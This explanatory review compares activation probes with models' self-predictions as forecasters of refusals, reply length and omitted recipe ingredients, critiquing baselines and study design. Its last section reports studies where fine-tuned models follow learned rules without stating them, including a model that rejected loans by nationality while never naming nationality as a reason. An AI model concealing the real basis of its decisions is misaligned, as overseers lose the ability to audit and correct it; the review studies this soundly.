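# Activation probes and a model's own self-prediction as forecasters of its behaviour

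## The two kinds of forecast and what makes a comparison fair

A language model reads a prompt and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers have two ways to forecast some feature of that reply before the model writes it. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, or they can ask the model what it would do, which is called self-prediction. Both kinds of forecast have practical uses. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes that let an operator stop the computation early, once the eventual answer is clear enough. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, proposes sending a request to a human reviewer whenever the model's prediction of whether it would refuse has low confidence.

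A comparison of activation probes and self-prediction should establish which is more accurate, whether self-prediction uses information that an outsider lacks, and whether the two fail on the same prompts. If they fail on different prompts, each can be used to check the other. Few experiments run both on the same model, prompts and labels, and the procedures below come from studies that each cover only one method.

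Suppose, for example, that someone asks a chat model how to open a lock without its key. Models differ in whether they explain or refuse. The request is the object-level prompt, meaning the prompt whose response is being forecast, and the forecast is a probability that the model will refuse.

### Training a probe

A typical language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) mainly studies, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can summarise the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token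 of its reply from that position.

Call that vector h. A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the forecast probability of refusal. Training picks the w and b that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. For each prompt the loss is −log p if the model refused and −log(1 − p) if it complied, and the training procedure minimises the average. Most versions add a penalty on large weights, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does for a probe of whether a sentence is grammatical. Some such restraint is necessary, because 2,048 free weights can fit a few hundred examples by accident. Kazei instead compresses each vector to 16 numbers before fitting. Where the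 target is a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as the share of attempts that succeed, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) swaps the logistic formula for a penalised linear regression.

The labels come from running the model. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and had it always choose the most probable next token, so that the same prompt would produce the same reply. In a separate call, the same model graded 235 replies as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals. These refusals are admissions of ignorance rather than objections to a harmful request, but the procedure would be the same for either. Kazei trained on four fifths of the questions and tested on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until every question had been used for testing.

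Two details of this procedure can make a probe look better or worse than it is. First, the probe's targets include the grader's mistakes. A second grader with web search agreed with Qwen's labels at a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Second, if a researcher tries all 29 layers and reports the one that scores best on the test data, that score may be partly due to chance. Kazei warns that margins within a couple of points of zero carry this bias. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to act or abstain, avoids it by choosing the layer using only the training data.

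### Asking the model

To test how well a model predicts its own refusals, Gondil first shows it a request and asks whether it would refuse, how confident it is from 1 to 5, and how harmful the request is. The model then receives the request itself in a fresh conversation. A classifier assigns the reply one of four grades, from full refusal to full compliance, and Gondil compares the prediction with that grade. The test covered 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each with two paraphrases.

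In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) use the same design for a much wider range of behaviour. They introduce the object-level prompt with words like "Suppose you were asked the following" and then ask about a property of the reply, such as its second character, whether it is an even number, or whether it favours the wealth-seeking option. They ask for a property because a model could answer "what would you say?" just by responding to the prompt. They also forbid written reasoning before the answer, so the model cannot draft a reply and inspect it.

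*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes one question that describes two situations and asks in which the model is more likely to take some action, and another that asks for a probability for a single item. Answers to the paired question can rank situations but don't give a rate for any of them.

The experimenter must also choose whether to read the model's answer from the words it writes or from the probabilities it gave to the candidate answer tokens. A model that puts 0.55 on "yes" and one that puts 0.99 on it will usually write the same word, so only the probabilities show the difference.

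Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how much the choice matters for numeric self-reports. They had eight open models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, at every turn of 100 conversations. When they took the most probable digit, the ratings fell on only a few values. Their entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.53 to 1.06 bits depending on the state, compared with 3.32 if all ten digits were used equally. The expected digit (each digit times its probability, added up) had an entropy of 0.85 to 1.54 bits, about the same as randomly sampled answers. It also agreed better with a probe for the same state at the moment of answering. For happiness, the rank correlation was 0.44, against 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a sampled one, though for impulsivity the three were about level. These are ratings of internal states, not forecasts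 of behaviour, so the figures apply to refusals only by analogy. But the reason for the loss seems general, since a single-word answer leaves out how much more probable it was than the alternatives.

A probe that reads a model's hidden state has far more information to work with than someone who sees the model's answer, or even the full set of answer probabilities. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three vision-language models, asked whether some object was present, and required a one-word answer. Probes could recover almost everything about the image from the hidden states, including the colours of objects that nobody had asked about. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained mostly information relevant to the answer, such as whether noise had corrupted the picture, and the written answer contained only a single bit.

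### An uneven contest

The largest difference between the forecasters is training. A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the behaviour it has to forecast, while researchers usually ask a model to predict its own behaviour without any training in the task. If the probe forecasts better, the labels may be the reason. Binder and colleagues make the comparison fairer by fine-tuning models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour; without this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. A simpler fix would be to leave the model unchanged and use some labelled examples to set the cut-off at which its probability of "yes" counts as a forecast of refusal. This could matter a good deal, because in Gondil's data Llama 3.1 405B distinguished requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as the Claude models did, but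 it predicted refusal so often that its accuracy was only 80.0%.

Training on labels also fits the probe to the researcher's definition of refusal, whereas the model has to guess that definition from the word "refuse". A reply like "I can't do X, but here is Y" may or may not count as a refusal. Gondil found that switching between a strict and a lenient definition changed self-prediction accuracy by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models.

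The two forecasts also come from different forward passes, which are runs of a text through all the model's layers. The probe takes its vector from the run that is about to produce the reply. The self-prediction comes from a run on the request plus a question about it. Because a token's hidden state depends on everything before it, an opening like "Suppose you were asked" changes the hidden states across the whole request. If the question comes after the request, the request's hidden states stay the same, and the model could in principle use them when it answers. Martorell and Bianchi put their questions after the request and found no strong evidence that the models used those states.

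The rating question shifted the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last response shifted it just as far. Where rating and probe were reliably associated, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the question and 2.0% when read before it. A question left in the conversation could therefore change the behaviour it asks about, which is the reason for the fresh context. But the fresh context only keeps the label unaffected by the question. The self-prediction still comes from a model in the disturbed state, and a fair test has to take the probe's input from the undisturbed run.

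Comparisons across papers are complicated by the access each method needs. Training a probe requires the model's weights, while self-prediction only requires being able to prompt the model. Kazei's probes therefore use open models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, whereas Gondil's questions went mostly to closed commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Any difference in accuracy between the two papers would reflect the models and prompts as much as the forecasting methods.

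### Scores and baselines

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. A forecaster can score well on it by knowing only what usually happens. A base-rate predictor, for example, ignores the particular prompt and always predicts the most common outcome. Binder and colleagues describe a model that completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, so always predicting "even" is 80% accurate. They count any self-prediction that fails to beat this baseline as a failure.

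Skill above base rate puts the correction into one number. With A for the forecaster's accuracy and B for the base-rate predictor's,

skill = (A − B)/(1 − B).

A skill of 0 means the forecaster does no better than the base rate, 1 means it makes no errors, and a negative value means it does worse than the base rate. In an invented test, a model complies with 80 of 100 requests, a probe forecasts its behaviour with 88% accuracy, and the model's self-prediction is 84% accurate. Always forecasting compliance, whatever the prompt, would produce 20 errors. The probe removes 8 of them and self-prediction removes 4, so their skills are 0.40 and 0.20, although their accuracies differ by only four percentage points. If the model had refused half the requests, the probe's 88% accuracy would give a skill of 0.76.

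A hundred prompts would not be enough to show whether the probe or the model's self-prediction is the better forecaster. If they disagree on 12 of the prompts, and the probe is right on 8 and the model on 4, two equally good forecasters would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 40% of the time. This calculation requires both to forecast the same prompts.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. If we pick at random one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the AUROC is the probability that the forecaster gave the refused one the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A forecaster that predicts refusal too often loses accuracy but need not lose any AUROC. The measure does need graded scores, however. If the experimenter keeps only the model's written "yes" or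 "no", its AUROC is just the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliances it predicted correctly, which makes the comparison with a probe's graded output uneven. Gondil uses d′ (d-prime), a related measure that works from yes-or-no answers. It converts the rate of correctly forecast refusals and the rate of false alarms to positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. A companion figure, the criterion, measures the forecaster's lean towards predicting refusal or compliance.

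For quantities such as reply length or success rate, the usual score is a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho. It compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the outcomes, giving 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Because only the order matters, a model that predicted half the true length for every reply would get a perfect score.

A high score on any of these measures can still come from the wording of the prompt alone. All 147 refusals in Kazei's data came on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly every such question names a year, so a classifier that looked only for recent dates would predict refusals fairly well. The remedy is to compare each forecast with that of a text-only predictor, which gets the prompt's wording and no hidden states. A common one, TF-IDF with logistic regression, weights each word by how often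 it occurs in the prompt and how rare it is elsewhere. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The same words may well predict refusals. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that even the number of tokens in a programming task predicts better than chance whether the model's first attempt will work, and so removed the linear effect of length from every hidden dimension before training a probe.

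Kazei builds four text-only predictors and counts only the hidden state's margin over the strongest one. The same test should apply to self-prediction. If a text-only predictor in the invented example reached 84%, the model's self-prediction would have added nothing beyond what could be predicted from the request's wording.

### Privileged compared with whom

A person can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access, and some researchers claim that language models have a version of it. But a model's prompt and weights together determine its hidden state, so anyone who has both can compute that state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a language model's internal computations are fully observable, unlike a human brain's. A model's access can therefore be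 privileged only relative to a particular outsider with specified data and computing power, and published definitions differ over who that outsider is.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, compare the model with an observer who knows only its input and output texts. Singh and colleagues require the answer to depend on features of the hidden states that nobody can recover from the input alone. Taken literally, this is impossible because the weights turn the input into the hidden states, so in practice their observer is a simple classifier working on the input. Binder and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the observer is a stronger model that has the first model's training data. In their experiments, they replace that data with examples of the first model's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares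 the model with another that has nearly identical internal knowledge.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as introspecting when it learns about itself through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper compares a model that infers its own settings from its own text to a patient who wakes, reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever, as anyone else holding the thermometer could. This standard is hard to meet when the reply is a single word, because a third party can send the model the original request and read the answer, using about as much computation as asking the model to predict itself. Predicting a long essay takes far less computation than generating it, so a model could have a real advantage over a third party limited to that amount.

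The operator of a probe predicts the model's behaviour from outside, but with access to its weights, the prompt and a record of its past behaviour. When a probe beats a self-prediction from an equally well-trained model, the hidden state contained usable information that the self-prediction did not reflect. A win for self-prediction is weaker evidence, because a linear probe on one layer at one token can miss information, and a better probe might close the gap. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that the result can also depend heavily on which method the probe is compared with. Forty-eight tokens into a model's reasoning, a hidden-state probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for TF-IDF on the visible text. A fine-tuned language model predicted better than TF-IDF from the same text, and across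 questions the hidden states did not beat every text-based method.

If a model does predict itself better than an outsider can, the most likely mechanism is what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. When asked whether it would refuse, the model internally computes the response it would give and checks whether that response is a refusal, without writing it down. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong sense, because the model would only be running its ordinary computation, with no need for a separate representation of its own states. The rival explanation is that the model answers from general knowledge of how assistants like it behave, which an outsider could share. Self-simulation is more plausible for some behaviours than for others. A decision to refuse may be settled by the end of the prompt, so a single forward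 pass could compute it. Predicting the four-hundredth word of a reply is harder because that word depends on the 399 before it, and a model that answers without writing anything cannot compute them one after another.

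## Forecasting the length of a reply: the probe does better

Reply length is easy to score because a program can count tokens. Forecasting it also helps companies that serve models to many users at once, because they can schedule requests better if they know which replies will be long. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) forecasts length both with probes and by asking the models. The probes did much better for the models tested. The paper concludes that models encode more about a coming reply than they can report, but this explanation is much less certain than the result itself.

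### The probes

Dong and colleagues trained probes for six attributes of a reply. Two are structural: the number of tokens and the number of steps in a maths solution. Another two concern content, namely which animal the model introduces when it continues a story and which option it picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning. The last two, which need an answer key, are whether the model gets a hard question right and whether its stance on a factual statement matches the truth. They wanted attributes that the first token wouldn't give away, so they dropped stories that named the animal in the first two words.

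They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. They also used the base model behind each, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Every model always generated the most probable next token, so its reply to a given prompt always had the same length.

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, not linear probes. For length, the forecast is

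v·ReLU(Wh + b) + c

where h is the hidden state, W, b, v and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared error on 60% of the examples, with 20% kept for validation and 20% for testing. Dong and colleagues tried eleven sizes of hidden layer, from 1 to 1,024 units, on every layer of the model, which comes to 352 combinations for a model with 32 layers. They report the test score of the best combination but do not state that the validation data picked it, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

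The forecast lengths correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. Dong and colleagues then tested each probe on a second dataset for the same task. For instance, they used a length probe trained on UltraChat, a collection of general chat prompts, to forecast the lengths of replies to AlpacaEval prompts. Accuracy fell, but the correlations stayed clearly positive.

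The way the researchers created extra examples may have helped the probes. They cut replies off several tokens before the end, took the hidden state at the cut and recalculated the label. They put each original and its cut versions in the same split, so the test data seem to have included both. Recognising that a reply is about to end is easier than forecasting its length from the prompt.

### The models' own estimates

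For comparison, Dong and colleagues told the chat models to "Estimate your answer length in tokens" and then answer. They gave the base models worked examples with the lengths filled in. They scored each model by the rank correlation between its estimates and the lengths of the replies it had given earlier, in a separate run without the instruction. The correlation was near zero for the base models and only slightly higher for most of the chat models, far below that of the probes.

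Models have little practice at counting tokens, but this explains less than it might seem to, because a rank correlation would barely penalise a model that estimated length in words. Asking for tokens could still lower the score if it led a model to give the same round number for most prompts. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) uses a test that would help here, in which a model is given a summary it has already written and asked how many tokens it contains. Errors on that task can't come from a failure to foresee the reply. Dong and colleagues have no such control.

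The separate run is a more serious problem. The instruction asks about the answer the model is about to give, and a model that has just written "150" may match its answer to that length. The estimate could then predict the reply that followed it well but the earlier reply poorly. The hypothetical wording that Binder and colleagues use would at least make the question and the label refer to the same reply.

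The probe was also trained on examples, whereas the chat models were given none. A few worked examples were not enough for the base models, but base models are also bad at following instructions, and a few examples are far fewer than a training set contains.

Dong and colleagues also have no text-only predictor, although the wording must matter, because a request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for a date. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) include one in *How Much is Left?*, for one model and one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. They used linear probes on the last token of the prompt. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's length and its TF-IDF word weights reduced this to 50.5, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. The wording therefore accounts for about half of the probe's improvement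 over guessing the median, and a better text-only predictor might account for more.

Neither the probe nor the text-only predictor could have reached zero error, because Merzouk and colleagues let the model choose its tokens partly at random. When they generated ten replies to each problem, a typical reply differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. If that is the lowest error possible when predicting from the prompt, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the median baseline, and the text-only predictor achieved 34%.

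So the hidden states contain information about length that a simple reading of the prompt misses. But this is not enough to support the inference that Dong and colleagues draw, because the model can also use the prompt's wording when it estimates the length of its reply. If wording predicts length on UltraChat as it does on GSM8K, a model whose estimates have almost no correlation with the real lengths has failed to use even the information in the prompt. That looks like a general failure at forecasting, which doesn't show that the model lacks access to its own states in particular.

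### Larger models, agents and long reasoning

A more recent comparison, *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), found almost no gap. It tested forecasts of how many tokens an agent would use in its next call or over the whole task. An agent here is a model that works through a task in a series of calls and uses tools in between. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, two of the forecasters used the model's own hidden states. TRAIL sorts the state at the last token into one of eight length ranges. EGTP, which comes from *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026), fits a linear regression to an average of the states, weighted by how uncertain the model was at each token. A third forecaster, TIE, uses only the text, embedded by a small separate model. All three learned from past runs, while the agent's own estimate had no training or correction.

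The table gives the average error, in tokens, of forecasts made for Qwen3.8-27B just before a call begins, on software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and on questions the agent answers by searching Wikipedia (Search-R1).

| Forecaster | Information used | Software repair | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | Last hidden state | 109.0 | 65.9 |
| EGTP | Averaged hidden states | 102.9 | 71.4 |
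| TIE | Text only | 99.0 | 67.7 |
| Self-prediction | The agent's estimate | 105.5 | 76.1 |

On software repair, the agent's estimate falls between the two hidden-state methods, and the text-only method beats all three. On search questions, the agent's estimate is the worst, but not by much. Ouyang and colleagues also average each method's error over four points in a run and divide it by the error from always guessing the median of past runs. The agent's estimate scores 0.82 and 0.84 on the two benchmarks, and the hidden-state methods score between 0.79 and 0.86. The agent therefore beats the median without any training, which is a very different result from a correlation near zero.

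The task explains some of this. During a run, the agent can see its own earlier calls, which show how much it tends to write. It may also inspect the files it will work on before a run starts. The token count includes the input to each call as well as the reply, so predicting it is not the same as predicting reply length. The probes may also be weaker than they could be, because Ouyang and colleagues adapted them from other uses and took the hidden states from the last layer. Dong and colleagues found that information about length peaks in the middle layers and partly fades by the end. Still, Qwen3.8-27B is much newer and larger than any model Dong and colleagues asked for estimates, and their finding may not hold for current models.

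The agents' estimates have other faults that average errors don't show. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the source of the self-prediction method, found that coding agents systematically underestimate their token use. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on repeated runs, agents gave a range that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time. Ranges given before a task contained it 52.7% of the time, and those given before a call 73.0%. Some labelled runs would be enough to correct both faults.

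It is still unclear whether training would remove the gap on chat prompts. Binder and colleagues' models became better at predicting other features of their replies after fine-tuning on their own behaviour, but neither Dong and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues tried this for length. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state a token count, but that model estimates how much hidden reasoning another system used, and it sees the finished solution and its length.

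Probes can also forecast how much reasoning a model will write before it answers. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken just before the reasoning began. On competition maths problems, the probes' forecasts had correlations above 0.8 with the number of reasoning tokens, across models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers did not ask the models for their own estimates or test a text-only predictor. Harder problems also get longer reasoning, so a probe that detected only difficulty would do well.

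The evidence is thinner for very long replies. Dong and colleagues dropped any reply over 1,000 tokens. Merzouk and colleagues dropped any that reached 1,024, which removed 31% of the test replies on their dataset of long reasoning problems. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to predict a related quantity, how far a model has got through its reasoning, and found that performance fell considerably on long examples.

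### Does a successful probe show a plan?

Dong and colleagues call their result "response planning", and by their definition any probe with non-trivial accuracy demonstrates it. In the ordinary sense, a plan is something the model forms in advance and then uses while writing, and a probe can succeed even if the model has no such plan. Merzouk and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to count down from a given number to zero, and their probe forecast the length with an average error of 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for forecasting the median. The starting number is in the prompt and fixes the length, so the probe only needed to detect information about that number in the activations. Similarly, a probe can forecast one of the six attributes, whether a model will get a medical question wrong, though the model presumably doesn't plan to get it wrong.

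Changing the hidden states gives stronger evidence than reading them. Merzouk and colleagues took the direction their probe had learned for the number of tokens remaining and added it to the hidden states at layer 24 while the model wrote. Mean length rose from 227 tokens to 283, and subtracting the direction reduced it to 155. Sheng and colleagues got a similar effect on reasoning length with a direction computed from the difference between hard and easy problems. In the Merzouk experiment, however, a small change at layer 8 that was meant to lengthen replies shortened them. These results show that the direction can influence length, but Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show the model relies on it in normal use. Merzouk and colleagues also did not check whether a random direction would have had the same effect.

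Ma and Rui (2026) ran a more direct test in *Where's the Plan?*, using rhyme instead of length. They gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and trained probes to forecast the last word of the second line. In the largest models of three families, the hidden state at the line break predicted the rhyme well. They then replaced that hidden state with the one from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear". If the model uses the information stored at the line break, its second line should rhyme with "fear".

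In Gemma-3-27B this worked in 63% of attempts at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never worked, even though the probes had succeeded on those models. Their rhymes did change when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the word "fright" itself, which suggests that these models use information from that word when they generate the rhyme. The patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is too large for the small sample to matter much. Ma and Rui conclude that a probe's success at a position is not by itself evidence that the model plans there.

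A probe can forecast length from a trace of the problem's difficulty, whether or not the model uses that trace. Whether the model uses it matters more for the claim that models cannot report what they encode. If the probe is inferring length from difficulty, topic and the form of the request, the model may have no estimate of its reply's length to report. If asked for one, the model would have to make the same inference without the thousands of measured replies from which the probe learned.

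## Forecasting which ingredients a recipe will leave out: the model does better

For reply length, probes beat the models' own estimates or roughly tied with them. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) found the opposite for forecasts of which of five common ingredients a recipe would leave out. The model's own forecast beat every probe, although the probes were trained on 900 labelled dishes and the model had no training in forecasting. This is a small, single-author study, and the paper doesn't specify which version of the model made the forecasts. The forecasting question was also very close to a request for the recipe itself, which may explain most of the model's success.

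### The experiment

Agarwal wanted to know whether a model that has learned a restriction can also report it. The restriction was to cook without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. These ingredients are common in many cuisines, and a program can search a recipe for their names. Agarwal used 900 dishes for training and 100 for testing. The test dishes deliberately included cuisines that were rare in training, such as Filipino and Polish.

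Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two ways. In the imitation version, the original model wrote a recipe for each training dish, and a program replaced any of the five banned ingredients with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. Agarwal then trained the model on the edited recipes, using prompts that never mentioned a restriction. In the reward version, the model wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes. A recipe's reward was the share of the five ingredients it left out, and training made the recipes with above-average rewards more probable. Given a plain request for a recipe, the imitation model left out all five ingredients 93.7% of the time and the reward model 96%.

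Agarwal ran a model once on the prompt for each dish and took the last token's hidden state from layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 (the final layer). At each layer, Agarwal trained a linear probe and a two-layer neural network to predict which ingredients would be missing from the recipe the model went on to write. For the self-prediction, Agarwal asked the model "what ingredients would you personally use?" and compared the answer with the recipe.

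### The result depends on the baseline

The 100 test dishes and five ingredients give 500 yes-or-no judgements. The recipes left out garlic 19% of the time, butter 73%, heavy cream 94%, soy sauce 72% and sugar 67%. A forecaster that always predicts "left out" is therefore right 65.0% of the time, the average of these rates.

A better base-rate predictor uses the most common outcome for each ingredient. It forecasts that every recipe will contain garlic and that none will contain the other four. It is right on 81 dishes for garlic, 73 for butter, 94 for heavy cream, 72 for soy sauce and 67 for sugar. In total, it gets 387 of the 500 judgements right (77.4%) without using any information about the dish.

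The table gives each forecaster's skill over each of the two baselines.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Errors in 500 | Skill over 65.0% | Skill over 77.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of each ingredient | 77.4% | 113 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Best linear probe (layer 24) | 81.6% | 92 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Best two-layer network (layer 24) | 83.8% | 81 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Self-prediction | 87.8% | 61 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

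Against the weaker baseline, the best probe seems to remove more than half of the errors. Against the stricter one, it removes 32 of 113 errors, and self-prediction removes 52. The two layer 8 probes show most clearly how the weaker baseline exaggerates skill. Both scored exactly 77.4%, matching the base rate on every ingredient, but would still have a skill of 0.35 against the weaker baseline. Agarwal reports both baselines and draws conclusions from the stricter one.

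Self-prediction is probably the better forecaster, but its four-point lead over the best probe amounts to 20 judgements and could be due to chance. How likely that is depends on how often the two were wrong about the same ingredient in the same dish, which Agarwal does not report. If they never were, they disagreed on 142 judgements and self-prediction was right on 81 of them. Two equally good forecasters would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. If they shared 40 errors, that probability falls below 2%. Both calculations treat the 500 judgements as independent, but they aren't, because each recipe supplies five of them.

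The 83.8% is the best score among eight probes, apparently chosen by their results on the test dishes, so it may be slightly too high. But the probes may also have been poorly fitted. At the final layer, the linear probe scored 68.4%, nine points below what it would have scored by ignoring the hidden state and learning only each ingredient's base rate. It had 4,096 weights per ingredient and 900 dishes to learn from, and the paper mentions no penalty on large weights. Agarwal takes the low score as a sign that less of the information remains in linear form at the final layer, but overfitting would also produce a low score.

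Nearly all of the best probe's advantage over the base rate came from soy sauce (14 points) and sugar (16 points). Agarwal points out that a recipe can lack an ingredient simply because the dish doesn't call for it, as with soy sauce in a Scandinavian salmon dish. A probe that detected only the cuisine could then do fairly well. The result for butter fits this reading. The recipes left out butter about as often as soy sauce, so there was as much room to improve on the base rate, but the probe gained at most a point. Knowing the cuisine may help less in predicting butter than in predicting soy sauce.

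The reason an ingredient is missing doesn't matter for a forecast, but it does matter for judging whether the hidden states add anything beyond the text. A text-only predictor could also infer the cuisine from the dish's name, and the study doesn't include one. Agarwal suggests moving the test to programming, with a ban on an outdated library function, where the task specification determines whether the function is relevant.

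### Which version of the model made the forecasts?

The paper doesn't identify the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, behind these numbers, but it can't be either of the versions that learned the restriction. If only 19% of recipes lack garlic, at most 19% can lack all five ingredients, whereas those versions left out all five at least 93.7% of the time. For them, the base-rate predictor would have been at least 93.7% accurate on every ingredient, leaving little to forecast.

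The figures look like those of a model with no restriction, most likely the original Llama. However, recipes left out about 78% of the five ingredients on average when reward training began, compared with 65.0% here. Different dishes may explain the gap.

Another possibility is a third fine-tuned version, which Agarwal rewarded for leaving out the banned ingredients when asked what it would use and for including them when asked what a chef would use. Throughout training, one reward fell whenever the other rose. This version ended up putting at least one banned ingredient in about 97% of its recipes, so the garlic figure doesn't rule it out.

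Despite this uncertainty, the comparison between the forecasters still holds if both used the same checkpoint. But the uncertainty weakens Agarwal's larger argument that, because self-prediction was so accurate, the fine-tuned models' failure to list their restrictions can't come from a general lack of access to them. If the 87.8% came from a model without restrictions, it isn't evidence of what the restricted models could access.

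### Forecasting a recipe by starting to write it

A recipe usually begins with a list of ingredients, so a model asked what it would use can answer by writing roughly the first part of the recipe. Self-simulation is therefore a natural explanation for the result, though here the model could do much of the simulation in writing. Binder and colleagues ask about a property of the reply to rule this out.

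The model has an advantage over the probe because it can use what it has already written. If it has listed honey, it can take this into account when deciding whether to add sugar, while the probe has only the hidden state from before the first word. A fairer test would ask the model whether the recipe will contain sugar and allow only "yes" or "no".

Another useful test would be to have the model write a second recipe from a reworded request and use that recipe as the forecast. If the second recipe matched the first on about 88% of the judgements, self-prediction would be no better than running the model twice, which an operator can do without asking the model about itself.

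The model may also have answered from what it knows about food. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw the exact test items, but that asking the same question about AI systems in general worked just as well. Agarwal has no such control, but in another part of the study the models said what a professional chef would use in the same 100 dishes. Scoring those answers against the recipes would show how much of the 87.8% came from general knowledge of cooking.

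### Forecasting an act and stating a rule

The two versions that learned the restriction almost never stated it. Agarwal asked them to list the ingredients they would use in a dish, and then any that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid. On average, the imitation model named 0.16 of the five banned ingredients and the reward model named 0.07.

Few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients, so five was never a realistic maximum. If the recipes in the forecasting test came from the original model, a typical dish contains about 1.75 of the five. The imitation model's output included less than a tenth of even that number.

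The original model scored 0.48, from which Agarwal concludes that fine-tuning removed some ability to report. That conclusion seems doubtful, since the original model had no restriction to report. The version that failed to learn the restriction scored highest, at 0.76, even though it used the banned ingredients in nearly every recipe. The measure gives credit for mentioning the right foods, whether or not the model avoids them.

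The restricted models did much better when asked what they would do. Agarwal's compliance test uses the question "If you were asked to cook {dish}, what ingredients would you include?", which calls for a self-prediction. The imitation model listed none of the five ingredients for 89.7% of dishes, and 93.7% of its recipes contained none. If the two figures cover the same dishes, forecast and recipe must have agreed on all five for at least 83% of them. Always forecasting a recipe with none of the five would have been right for 93.7% of dishes, so this agreement is not evidence of skill. But it does show that a single model can mostly forecast its behaviour correctly while hardly ever stating the rule that behaviour follows.

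The model can forecast what a recipe will leave out by applying its habits to the dish in the question, but to state the rule it has to identify what its recipes for many dishes have in common, which writing a recipe never requires. Training may also have made the rule harder to express, because a statement that the model avoids garlic has to include the word "garlic", which training made less probable. When asked what a professional chef would use, the original model included at least one banned ingredient for 93.0% of dishes, the imitation model for 35.7% and the reward model for 13.7%.

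Agarwal also added to the imitation data 20 examples in which the model named all five ingredients when asked about its restrictions. The average stayed at 0.16. However, when told in the question that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, the model named at least one of them 43% of the time, up from 19% without the examples.

Other experiments have found the same gap between following a rule and stating it. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes training Llama 3.1 8B, the model Agarwal used, on an invented board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares. The model learned to play but gave the wrong rules when asked. In *Do models say what they learn*, a preliminary study, a 7-billion-parameter model learned through rewards to approve loans for Canadians and reject them for Americans. It followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new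 cases and never gave nationality as a reason. Neither study asked its model to forecast individual moves or decisions, so they don't show whether the models could have done so.

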